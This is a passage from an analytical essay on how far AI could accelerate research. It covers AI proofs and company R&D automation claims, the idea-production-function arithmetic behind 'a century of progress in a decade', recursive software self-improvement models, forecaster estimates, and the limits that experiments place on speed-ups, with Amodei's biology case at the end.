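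People's difficulty understanding AI-written proofs may matter less if AI systems also do the next round of research. An AI system can search millions of lines of Lean code for a useful technique, even if no person has read them. Mathematicians can also use AI to simplify and explain proofs. If that takes months, the difficulty is temporary. But if AI systems produce proofs much faster than anyone can explain them, people will find it increasingly hard to judge which questions are worth asking next.

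### AI research

AI research is harder to check than mathematics. Anyone can run a program and see whether it works, but finding out whether a result holds for other models takes new experiments, and experts often disagree about whether the result was worth finding.

The best-known measures of progress come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and there is no independent figure to compare them with.

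The 26% of the work that Claude leads doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If those tasks had taken up 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, the researchers would have 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much time for everything else. The true gain would be smaller if they had to spend time checking Claude's work, and larger if Claude also ran useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. This calculation suggests less than a doubling of the pace of research, and Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling.

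OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This claim also rests on OpenAI's own measurements. The word "intern" seems about right, because people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to the news site Help Net Security.

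The Economist reports that a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI wrote a paper that passed the first round of review for a leading AI conference. More than two-thirds of the human-written papers also passed that round. It is impressive that a machine could do this, but one paper that most human authors could have matched doesn't show superhuman ability.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions, using an OpenAI model, had much the same outcome.

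Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the authors may have favoured approaches like their own. AI companies have since released better models. But the result fits the record in mathematics. It is easy to check whether code runs, and developers can train models on that. It is much harder to check whether an experiment answers an interesting question, and the agents did badly at that.

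Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts that AI systems will be fully able to develop better AI systems by 2028. Clark knows the company's internal results, but he has an interest in its success. His prediction is not evidence of what AI systems could do in 2026, when people still chose the research priorities at both companies.

### Biology

Claims in biology are the hardest to judge, because their credibility often depends on slow laboratory work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The Economist, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called it a potential successor to CRISPR, the most widely used gene-editing tool.

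A research group in Copenhagen gave The New York Times a different account, saying it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If Claude relied on those findings, the discovery took four years of human work as well as Claude's, and it would be wrong to compare Claude's few days or weeks with a human project that started from nothing.

Claude might still have made an important contribution. A colleague who looks at four years of results and sees what the enzymes could be used for deserves credit. To judge how much credit Claude deserves, outsiders would need to know what the group told it, when, and what the group had already concluded. Even a new enzyme system would be a long way from replacing CRISPR. Biologists would have to show that it cuts the right piece of DNA in human cells, rarely cuts anything else, and can reach the cells that need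 treatment.

OpenAI's work on brain disease is less contentious. According to the company's description, quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, it divided a large dataset on the mouse brain among thousands of agents. Each agent studied what happened when one gene stopped working properly, read the relevant papers and proposed an explanation. OpenAI's researchers estimated that people would need months to a year for a comparable analysis. The agents reproduced earlier human findings and suggested new ones. They also rated how new and valuable the ideas were, and their ratings agreed with those of human experts.

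These are again a company's own estimates, and its researchers say biologists still need to test the proposed explanations. As with Co-Scientist and Robin, described earlier, AI greatly shortened the reading and analysis but not the experiments.

### Can AI systems form new concepts?

In nearly all these cases, people had already asked the question. Great advances in science often also require new concepts, and critics doubt that a system trained on existing texts can produce them. Genewein and colleagues ask whether a model trained only on what people knew before Isaac Newton could have discovered his physics.

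Such a model could have read Johannes Kepler's rules for how planets move and Galileo's work on falling objects. It could probably have made better tables of planetary positions by finding patterns in the old ones. But a model that only extended familiar patterns wouldn't have found Newton's law that every object attracts every other with a force that depends on their masses and the distance between them. Newton developed a new kind of mathematics to work out the law's consequences, and the same law explained the orbits of planets, the tides and the fall of an apple.

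Noahpinion is more optimistic, arguing that much innovation comes from combining ideas from different fields. AI systems can read far more widely than any person, so they should be good at this. Newton combined Kepler's astronomy with Galileo's mechanics, so the difference between combining old ideas and inventing new ones isn't sharp. Perhaps the best test of a new concept is whether it explains many things and helps people solve problems its inventor never considered.

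Nobody can run the Newton experiment properly, because too few texts survive from before his time to train a capable model. If the model failed, it might just be for lack of data. Unsolved mathematical problems are a partial substitute, since their solutions can't have been in the training data.

The results so far show that these systems can do more than repeat what they have read, contrary to the strongest form of scepticism. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed the exponential time hypothesis or something stronger, yet two companies' models found methods that appear to disprove it. The idea that it might be false wasn't new, though, since a few experts, including Williams, had publicly doubted it. The Yang–Mills proof is weaker evidence of originality because it continues Balaban's work.

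The Riemann proof comes closest to a new concept. It builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge says that he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The central idea therefore seems to have come partly from a person. That idea may prove as fruitful as Newton's, or the proof may mostly be an enormous combination of known methods. Mathematicians can't tell until they understand the proof better.

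Even an AI system that solved every famous problem it was given would not have shown that it could formulate problems itself, as Newton did. A mathematician who gives a system the Riemann hypothesis has already told it what to prove and how to recognise success, whereas nobody told Newton that the Moon and a falling apple posed the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing this kind of judgement by giving agents open-ended tasks, which the agents failed. Noahpinion also concedes that AI may be progressing more slowly on open-ended conceptual work, but expects that to change.

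Training on problems with checkable answers might not fix this weakness. The Economist warns that it could make AI systems even more uneven, superhuman in some fields and prone to laughable errors in others. But it also describes early work, led by Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in which training a language model on protein folding appeared to improve its general reasoning. If skills carry over in this way, practice at proving theorems might also make AI systems better at choosing questions.

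How much AI could speed up research depends heavily on whether it can choose questions and form concepts. Suppose these tasks make up a tenth of the thinking in research and only people can do them. Even if AI did the rest instantly and every researcher switched to these tasks, the thinking would go only ten times faster.

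## How much progress a large increase in research effort would buy

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function to argue that if AI systems did most of the thinking in research, including the parts that now need people, the world would probably make a century of progress in less than ten years.

### A century of progress in ten years

With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, the formula is

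growth rate of A = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

As before, research effort (S) growing by 4% a year makes technology (A) grow by 1.25% a year. After a century, technology reaches about 3.5 times its present level. Reaching that level in ten years takes growth of about 12.5% a year, ten times the normal rate.

To reach that rate at once, S^0.75 has to become ten times as large, since A hasn't changed yet. So S must rise by a factor of

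10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5

Effort then has to keep growing, because each advance makes the next one harder. When technology advances ten times as fast, fishing out also happens ten times as fast, and effort has to grow by

2.4 × 12.5 / 0.75 = 40% a year

Over the decade, the initial jump and the later growth together give

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate is slightly too low because they compound the 40% once a year instead of continuously. At the end of the decade, new ideas would be as hard to find as they would normally be in a hundred years. Over those hundred years, effort would have to grow 4% a year, or 50-fold in total, just to maintain normal progress. Making progress ten times as fast at the end of the decade would therefore take 21.5 × 50, or about 1,100 times today's effort.

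Nobody could increase research effort 21.5-fold overnight. If it rose steadily instead, they find that it would have to about double every year.

### How fast AI research effort might grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow much faster than that. Their projections start when AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. In their conservative case, training runs stop getting bigger at that point, and AI doesn't set off a cycle of ever faster AI research. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running AI systems doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

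They calculate that this would raise the level of technology about 50-fold, equal to more than 300 years of normal progress. Solving the formula exactly gives about 33-fold, or 280 years. In their aggressive case, research effort grows 25-fold a year.

The trends behind these projections have been measured, but only roughly. As of 2025, the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level was falling threefold a year, and the amount available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. In late 2022, running a GPT-3.5 model cost $20 per million tokens. Less than three years later, running a better model cost about $0.04 per million. The recent figures are uncertain, partly because companies don't publish them all. For growth in the computing power used in training runs between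 2022 and 2024, the 90% range is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year.

The step from computing power to research effort is mostly guesswork. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a tenfold gain in training efficiency lets a company run about ten times as many AI researchers of the same ability. In a footnote, they suggest a weaker link, in which doubling the number of researchers takes a fourfold gain in efficiency. Under the weaker link, the conservative case would produce a 100,000-fold rise in effort, worth about 180 years of progress.

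The biggest guess in the calculation is that AI systems will match human research effort at all. The calculation doesn't provide a date for this, because it starts from the point where they already have. It also assumes that an hour of AI thinking is equally useful in mathematics, medicine and engineering, and it leaves out the time needed for experiments, which would slow progress in many fields.

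Measured in doublings, AI effort would grow about 80 times as fast as human effort, since it would double 4.6 times a year and human effort once in 18 years. The often-repeated claim that AI's thinking grows more than 500 times as fast as human thinking uses a larger number because it compares yearly percentage increases. A 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% increase in human effort.

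### What changes with λ and β

The table shows how the result depends on λ, the exponent for duplicated work. The second column gives the total rise in effort needed to make a century of progress in a decade, assuming growth jumps to ten times its normal rate at the start. The third gives the progress made in ten years if effort grows fivefold each year.

| λ | Rise in effort needed | Progress in the conservative case |
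|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500-fold | 320 years |
| 0.75 | 1,100-fold | 280 years |
| 0.5 | 5,000-fold | 220 years |
| 0.3 | 110,000-fold | 120 years |
| 0.25 | 500,000-fold | 90 years |

In the bottom row, even a ten-million-fold rise in research effort isn't quite enough, because most of the increase comes late in the decade and has little time to produce results.

The table has no column for β because it cancels out. A larger β reduces progress in the fast decade and in a normal century equally. β matters only if fishing out becomes worse than it has been. If technology grew at 1.25% today but β were 4.8 from now on, the conservative case would give about 150 years of progress. β would have to more than triple before the result fell below a century.

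So the conclusion holds even if both exponents change a lot, but it is more sensitive to λ than to β, and λ is harder to measure. Bloom and colleagues assumed a value for λ and then estimated β from historical data. The 20-fold rise in research effort since 1930 also doesn't show whether either exponent would stay the same during a ten-million-fold rise.

A different formula could change the answer more than different exponents. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try one suggested by the economist Phil Trammell:

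growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

Here θ is a constant, and every tenfold rise in effort adds the same amount to growth. This might be realistic if researchers first share out the tasks they can do in parallel, and are then left with tasks they must do in sequence. The formula does not include fishing out, and at today's level of effort a small increase has the same effect as it would with a λ of 0.75. A ten-million-fold rise in effort would take growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year.

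That is 13 times the normal rate, but only at the end of the decade. If effort grew fivefold each year, growth would average about 10.6%, which would produce roughly 70 years of progress in ten years. Accounting for fishing out would reduce this further. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their case is no longer clear under this formula. A very large speed-up still seems likely if AI reaches their starting point, but a century of progress in a decade is less certain than their main calculation suggests.

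### Three companies with the same computing power

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the effect of more and faster researchers without relying on historical growth rates. They compare three imaginary companies and consider only research on AI algorithms.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
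| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | All at the median of a leading AI company | Mixed, as in a company that has hired quickly | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. All three companies have the same total computing power, so comparing them isolates the effect of the researchers' speed, number and ability.

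Most people would expect SlowCorp's 800 ordinary researchers to achieve very little in a week, even with huge amounts of computing power. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of its year or less. They argue that if having fewer, slower researchers would reduce progress this much, having more and faster ones should increase it greatly. They estimate that AutomatedCorp would make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

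They also allow for duplicated work. NormalCorp has five times as many researchers as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. If λ is 0.7 for the first increase and only 0.3 for the second, each increase roughly triples output.

NormalCorp has about 155 times as much useful labour as SlowCorp, including the 50-fold difference in time. If it makes only ten times as much progress, returns are already diminishing strongly, with output growing roughly as labour to the power of 0.46. Someone who expects AutomatedCorp to be only twice as fast as NormalCorp must believe that returns diminish much more steeply above today's level of labour than below it.

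Companies choose their mix of researchers and chips to suit current prices, so a large change in either could leave them short of the other. In Greenblatt and Lifland's example, a wheat farmer would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the water, but wouldn't gain much from a hundred times as much. But they argue that AI research has already adapted to a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing power since 2012, which suggests that today's mix isn't special.

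The companies in that history had years to adapt. But SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and no working methods designed for that ratio. If it had always worked under these conditions, it would probably have automated far more of its experiments and might do much better. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the harm from slower researchers, and so the gain from faster ones.

A commenter on *Slow corporations* also argued that AI researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the latest training runs, because some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. The number of such experiments hasn't grown ten-million-fold, since the training runs have grown too. Greenblatt answered that AI researchers could aim for somewhat smaller models and improve those very quickly.

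Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine a civilisation of aliens who do research 50 times as slowly as we do. The aliens might wonder whether researchers as fast as those at a company like NormalCorp would be useful to them, and we know they would be. Unless we have evidence that returns to speed start to fall sharply at exactly human speed, we should expect a similar gain from the next increase. This makes a large speed-up plausible, but the figures of 10 and 20 are still guesses about companies that nobody has observed.

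### When AI research could speed itself up

The three companies show what a fixed improvement in labour might achieve. But if AI researchers improve AI, the next generation of researchers will be better too, and progress could keep accelerating. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether this could happen through better software alone, without additional chips.

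In a simplified example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress continues but slows.

Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers can write them in a month and a half, and the third doubling takes just over a month. Extending the pattern gives

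2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 8 months

for an infinite number of doublings. Real software would reach a physical limit first, but it might improve a great deal before then.

Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly the problems become harder. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so progress accelerates if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work. Eth and Davidson measure this with the return on research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if the return is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

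Estimates from past software research are mostly above 1 but vary a lot. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under given limits) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. After accounting for improvements that these studies leave out, Forethought suggests a value between 1 and 4 for AI software.

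Those estimates come from periods when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress probably depended on that growth. To allow for this, Eth and Davidson lower their range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the number of chips is fixed. That range includes values well above and below 1, so we can't tell from this evidence whether progress would accelerate.

Even without acceleration, AI could improve quickly for a while. If the first doubling took a month and the return were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times as efficient in just under a year, and further gains would come more slowly. If the return were 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

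For technology as a whole, the corresponding number is λ/β, or about 0.3. Technology as a whole therefore can't sustain its own acceleration in this way, even if each advance made researchers proportionally more productive. AI software might, because researchers have found it much easier to improve.

### Why the feedback still looks too weak

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI did all AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the feedback is already strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration while people still do part of the work. The paper calls an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more human researchers or more computing power from outside.

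They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. The condition is

return on research × extra research effort per point × points from better algorithms > 1

They set the return on research at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year while research effort has also tripled. The last factor is about 6.5, so tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises the score by about seven points. The condition is then met if each point increases research effort by at least 15%.

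For example, suppose researchers triple the efficiency of their algorithms and gain seven points. For the next tripling to come as quickly, research effort must also triple. The seven points provide that increase if each adds about 17% to research effort. If each adds less, progress slows unless companies hire more people or buy more chips. The 15% figure is slightly lower because it assumes continuous compounding.

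To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required about a twelvefold gain.

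Feedback can speed up progress even if it isn't self-sustaining. With a gain of 9% per point, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.6% to research effort. In this model, such feedback would eventually more than double the rate of progress, provided that people and chips kept increasing as before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a separate model, in which AI can progress rapidly without amplifying its own improvements, and the amplification can begin before anyone notices faster progress.

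The 9% estimate is probably too high. Engineers tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and labour is only one part of AI research. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. Even a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three. If research effort still only tripled each year, the return on research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%. The reported fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but METR's twofold gain wouldn't. However, effort may also be more than tripling each year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown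 100-fold in six months.

The judgement that feedback is still too weak is reasonable but could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and expect the effect of each point to increase. When a model can do half of a researcher's tasks, the other half remains a bottleneck, but most of that bottleneck disappears once a model can do nearly all of them. An average over the past two years could therefore miss a sharp rise in the effect with the most recent models.

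Acceleration could also end soon after it started. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, training would still cost half as much as before. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without becoming much better at medicine or engineering. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near future than one across all abilities.

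### What forecasters expect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI began to speed up AI research.

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would start growing three times as fast by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave this a 20% chance. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave it 8%.

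Others are more confident. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI's improvements to its own software would produce accelerating progress. In May 2026, Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

These numbers describe different events, so they don't all contradict each other. An AI system could build a successor without making progress three times as fast, especially if a chip shortage slowed it down. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate also assumes that AI has already taken over AI research, whereas METR's forecasters had to consider whether that would happen by 2029. The forecasters' answers are more than a year old and predate most of the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues used.

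The conservative case for a century of progress in a decade assumes that algorithms improve more slowly than they do today, so a low chance of acceleration would not refute it. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters could still accept that case if they expect AI to eventually match human researchers in most fields.

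## What experiments and waiting times would still hold back

Researchers spend time running experiments, getting permission for them and waiting for the results. Faster thinking would leave much of that time unchanged. The calculation of a century of progress in a decade leaves it out, treating research as only thinking.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 60 months. Researchers spend 24 months thinking (40%), 30 months on laboratory work (50%) and 6 months on incompressible waiting (10%), perhaps while mice grow old. AI systems then do the thinking 100 times as fast, and robots do the laboratory work 25 times as fast. The project now takes

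24/100 + 30/25 + 6 = 7.44 months

which makes it about 8 times as fast as before. Waiting used to take up a tenth of the project and now takes up four-fifths of it.

The same reasoning works for any project. If a part takes up a fraction f of the original time and becomes s times as fast, it now takes f/s of that time. The speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + w)

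Here f₁ and f₂ are the shares of thinking and laboratory work, and w is the share of time that cannot be shortened. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel.

However fast the other parts become, the speed-up can't exceed 1/w, which is 10 in this example. Making the thinking a million times as fast, rather than 100 times, would raise the speed-up only from 8.1 to 8.3. Halving the wait instead would raise it to 13.5. If only the thinking became faster, the speed-up couldn't exceed 1.7.

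The law assumes that the project still consists of the same tasks, but a better researcher might answer the question with half the experiments, or without mice. The law also describes only how long one project takes. With 100 times as many laboratories working in parallel, a field could get 100 times as many results a year, even if each project took as long as before. The extra laboratories would help much less if each project depended on the result of the previous one.

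### Nine tasks in biomedical research

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to biomedicine. It divides a project into nine tasks: reviewing what is known, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval and permits, running the experiments, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and publishing it. It counts only running the experiments as physical work.

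They then searched the literature up to March 2025 and found 20 measured or claimed speed-ups in 16 publications. Most were either less than 3 times or more than 10 times for physical tasks and 50 times for thinking. They estimated from the lower group that current AI could make both kinds of work about twice as fast. They used the higher group to choose speed-ups that much more advanced AI might achieve, which were 25 times for physical work and 100 times for thinking.

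The large speedups mostly come from single tasks under good conditions. One AI system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, while human editors reported needing 10 to 40 hours. Another analysed gene activity in 5 minutes instead of 10 to 12 hours. Whole projects speed up much less. A company that runs experiments for customers in a remote-controlled laboratory claims to produce data 90 times as fast as usual, but by its own figures the time to publication fell only from about two years to one.

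To estimate the effect on a whole project, Hebenstreit and colleagues imagine one that takes 36 months, about as long as a doctorate. It has 24 months of thinking and 12 months of physical work, 3 of which cannot be shortened. The table gives the project's length in months.

| | Physical work at today's speed | 2 times as fast | 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking at today's speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
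| Thinking 2 times as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Thinking 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Current AI would therefore make the project 1.8 times as fast, and the most advanced AI would make it 10 times as fast. The second figure depends almost entirely on the assumed 3 months of incompressible time. If 9 of the 12 months of physical work were incompressible, the project would take 9.4 months even with the most advanced AI, which is less than 4 times as fast.

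Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to apply the estimates to a project each had led. These projects had taken 72 months on average, with 73% of the time spent on the eight tasks classed as thinking. All seven who answered about designing experiments thought a hundredfold speed-up was too high. Seven of the eight thought the same about forming hypotheses, and seven also thought 25-fold was too high for running experiments. They were less doubtful about paperwork, with half finding a hundredfold speed-up plausible for writing the paper and four of seven finding it plausible for ethics approval. One researcher pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another had to measure an effect three months after a treatment.

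If they are right that robots can't make experiments 25 times as fast, and robots only make them twice as fast, the 36-month project would take 7.7 months, a 4.7-fold speed-up. Eight people is a very small sample, and knowing how experiments work doesn't make someone good at predicting AI. They also answered before AI systems produced the mathematical results of 2026. Those results might have made them less doubtful about hypotheses, but they give no reason to expect faster blood sampling.

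Some of the waiting comes from institutions. In studies that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study, but reviewers spend only about six hours on a paper in each round, so nearly all of that time is waiting. Journals and ethics committees could shorten these waits. Other scientists can use a result as soon as its authors post it online, so slow publication delays the authors' careers more than it delays science.

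### AI research with 900 times as much thinking

Experiments take time in AI research too, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee. In this scenario, each copy has the employee's skills and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company can do 900 times as much thinking, but its computing power for experiments grows only at the usual rate.

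In the March 2024 interviews, the researchers estimated overall that AI would progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. The table gives the speed-ups implied by their individual answers, which depended on how much progress they were asked to consider.

| Researcher | 3 to 5 years of normal progress | 10 years | 30 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | 20 |
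| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | – |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 10 | – |

If progress depended only on thinking, and λ were 0.75 as in the calculation of a century in a decade, 900 times as much thinking would make progress about 160 times as fast. All five answers are far lower. Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time and computing power that experiments need, and one said experiments already had to wait for chips.

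They disagreed most about how much careful thinking could save on experiments. AI researchers could remove errors from the code, stop failing experiments early and test ideas on smaller models. Researcher 3 thought smaller experiments would make the experimental work 10 times as fast, while researcher 5 expected a gain of only 15% to 20%. They disagreed partly because some methods that work in large models fail in small ones. One researcher gave the example of training with human feedback, which worked for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

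The answers aren't very consistent. Researcher 5's four estimates for particular improvements multiply to about 1.5, but they expected overall progress to be at least 3 times as fast. Researcher 3's lowest estimates multiply to 400, but their overall estimate was 20. Savings in coding time could explain some of the first gap, and overlap between the improvements could explain the second. But the figures look more like intuitions than calculations. The interviewers found the five researchers through their own contacts, and think the answers best represent the views of people who expect fast progress.

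### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists have a formula for how well one input can replace another. For research, a simple version is

output = (½ × T^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where T is the amount of thinking and E is the amount of experimental equipment, both equal to 1 today. The exponent ρ (rho) is the substitution parameter. If ρ is 1, enough extra thinking can fully make up for a lack of equipment. If it is very negative, output depends on whichever input is scarcer, much as extra drivers are useless to a company without more lorries.

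Suppose equipment stays at 1 and the amount of thinking grows without limit. If ρ is below zero, T^ρ shrinks to zero, and output approaches

(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

With ρ at −1, even unlimited thinking would only double output. The table gives the result for other cases.

| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 900 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
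| 0 | 3.2 | 30 | No ceiling |

Small amounts of extra thinking have similar effects in every row, so we can learn little about very large increases from small ones. A company that gave its researchers ten times as much help could easily fail to notice whether ρ was −0.5 or −0.2, even though the ceiling is eight times as high at −0.2.

The interviews allow a rough estimate of ρ. With equal weights, a speed-up of 2 from 900 times as much thinking corresponds to a ρ of about −1, and a speed-up of 20 to about −0.07. In the comparison of three companies described earlier, Greenblatt and Lifland guessed that 2,500 times as much labour would make AI progress 10 to 20 times as fast. That implies ρ is between about −0.24 and −0.12, if we ignore their assumption that the extra researchers are also more able. Both estimates are based on people's guesses about imaginary companies, not on measurements.

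*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gives an estimate in a footnote. It uses US data in which about 70% of research spending goes to labour, weights thinking at 0.7 and physical inputs at 0.3, and combines them with a formula equivalent to setting ρ at 0. Making progress ten times as fast then takes 80 times as much thinking at first, compared with 21.5 times if only thinking matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that physical limits would slow progress but probably not prevent a century's worth in a decade, because they expect AI research effort to grow far more than 80-fold.

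However, the share of spending is evidence only for the weights, and ρ matters more. If thinking has a weight of 0.7 but ρ is −0.5, unlimited thinking would raise effective research effort only 11-fold. With λ at 0.75, technology would then advance about 6 times as fast, so a tenfold speed-up would be impossible with today's equipment. If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling on effort would be about 400-fold, and a tenfold speed-up would be possible at first. The case for a century of progress in a decade therefore depends on ρ, which nobody has measured under anything like these conditions.

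But the amount of equipment wouldn't stay fixed for ten years. If thinking became almost free, companies would have a strong reason to spend more on laboratories and chips. In this formula, ten times as much equipment raises the ceiling tenfold, whatever the value of ρ. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to direct human workers at first and use robots later. But they note that building a power station or an advanced factory takes one to three years, so equipment would probably limit progress most in the first few years of the transition.

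### Amodei's case for fast biology

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, even though experiments are slow. His definition of powerful AI, which he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*, includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He imagines it designing experiments, telling people or robots how to run them, and analysing data.

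He starts from the claim that a few discoveries account for most progress. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new method for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks much more talent could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold.

He has several reasons for thinking that talent is the limit. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The successful projects were often small, so money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so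 AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

This is a good argument that biology has room for better ideas, but weaker evidence for a tenfold increase. Repeated discoveries may partly reflect the advantages of early success described earlier. Biologists spent part of the 25 years before CRISPR gene editing doing the experiments that showed what CRISPR does in bacteria, so not all of that time was wasted. A list of famous discoveries also leaves out equally clever ideas that failed when someone tested them.

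Amodei accepts that experiments set a limit. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a century in one year. Both would require progress at least 100 times as fast, but the longer period leaves time for more rounds of experiments. If a round takes a year, nobody can learn from a failure and try again within that year, however many experiments they run at once. In ten years they can do ten rounds, each with a huge number of experiments.

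*Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to the essay, describes how slow such rounds can be. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in most molecular biology experiments, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day, and the bacterium *E. coli* about every 20 minutes. McCarty also argues that biologists lack the data to predict even simple results. For example, they can't reliably tell whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it.

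McCarty doesn't think these limits are permanent. Another bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles every 9.4 minutes and might replace *E. coli* in some experiments. Methods that copy DNA without living cells could save a day or two. Able researchers could find such methods and so shorten some waits that are unavoidable with today's methods.

### How much can a better reasoner learn from little data?

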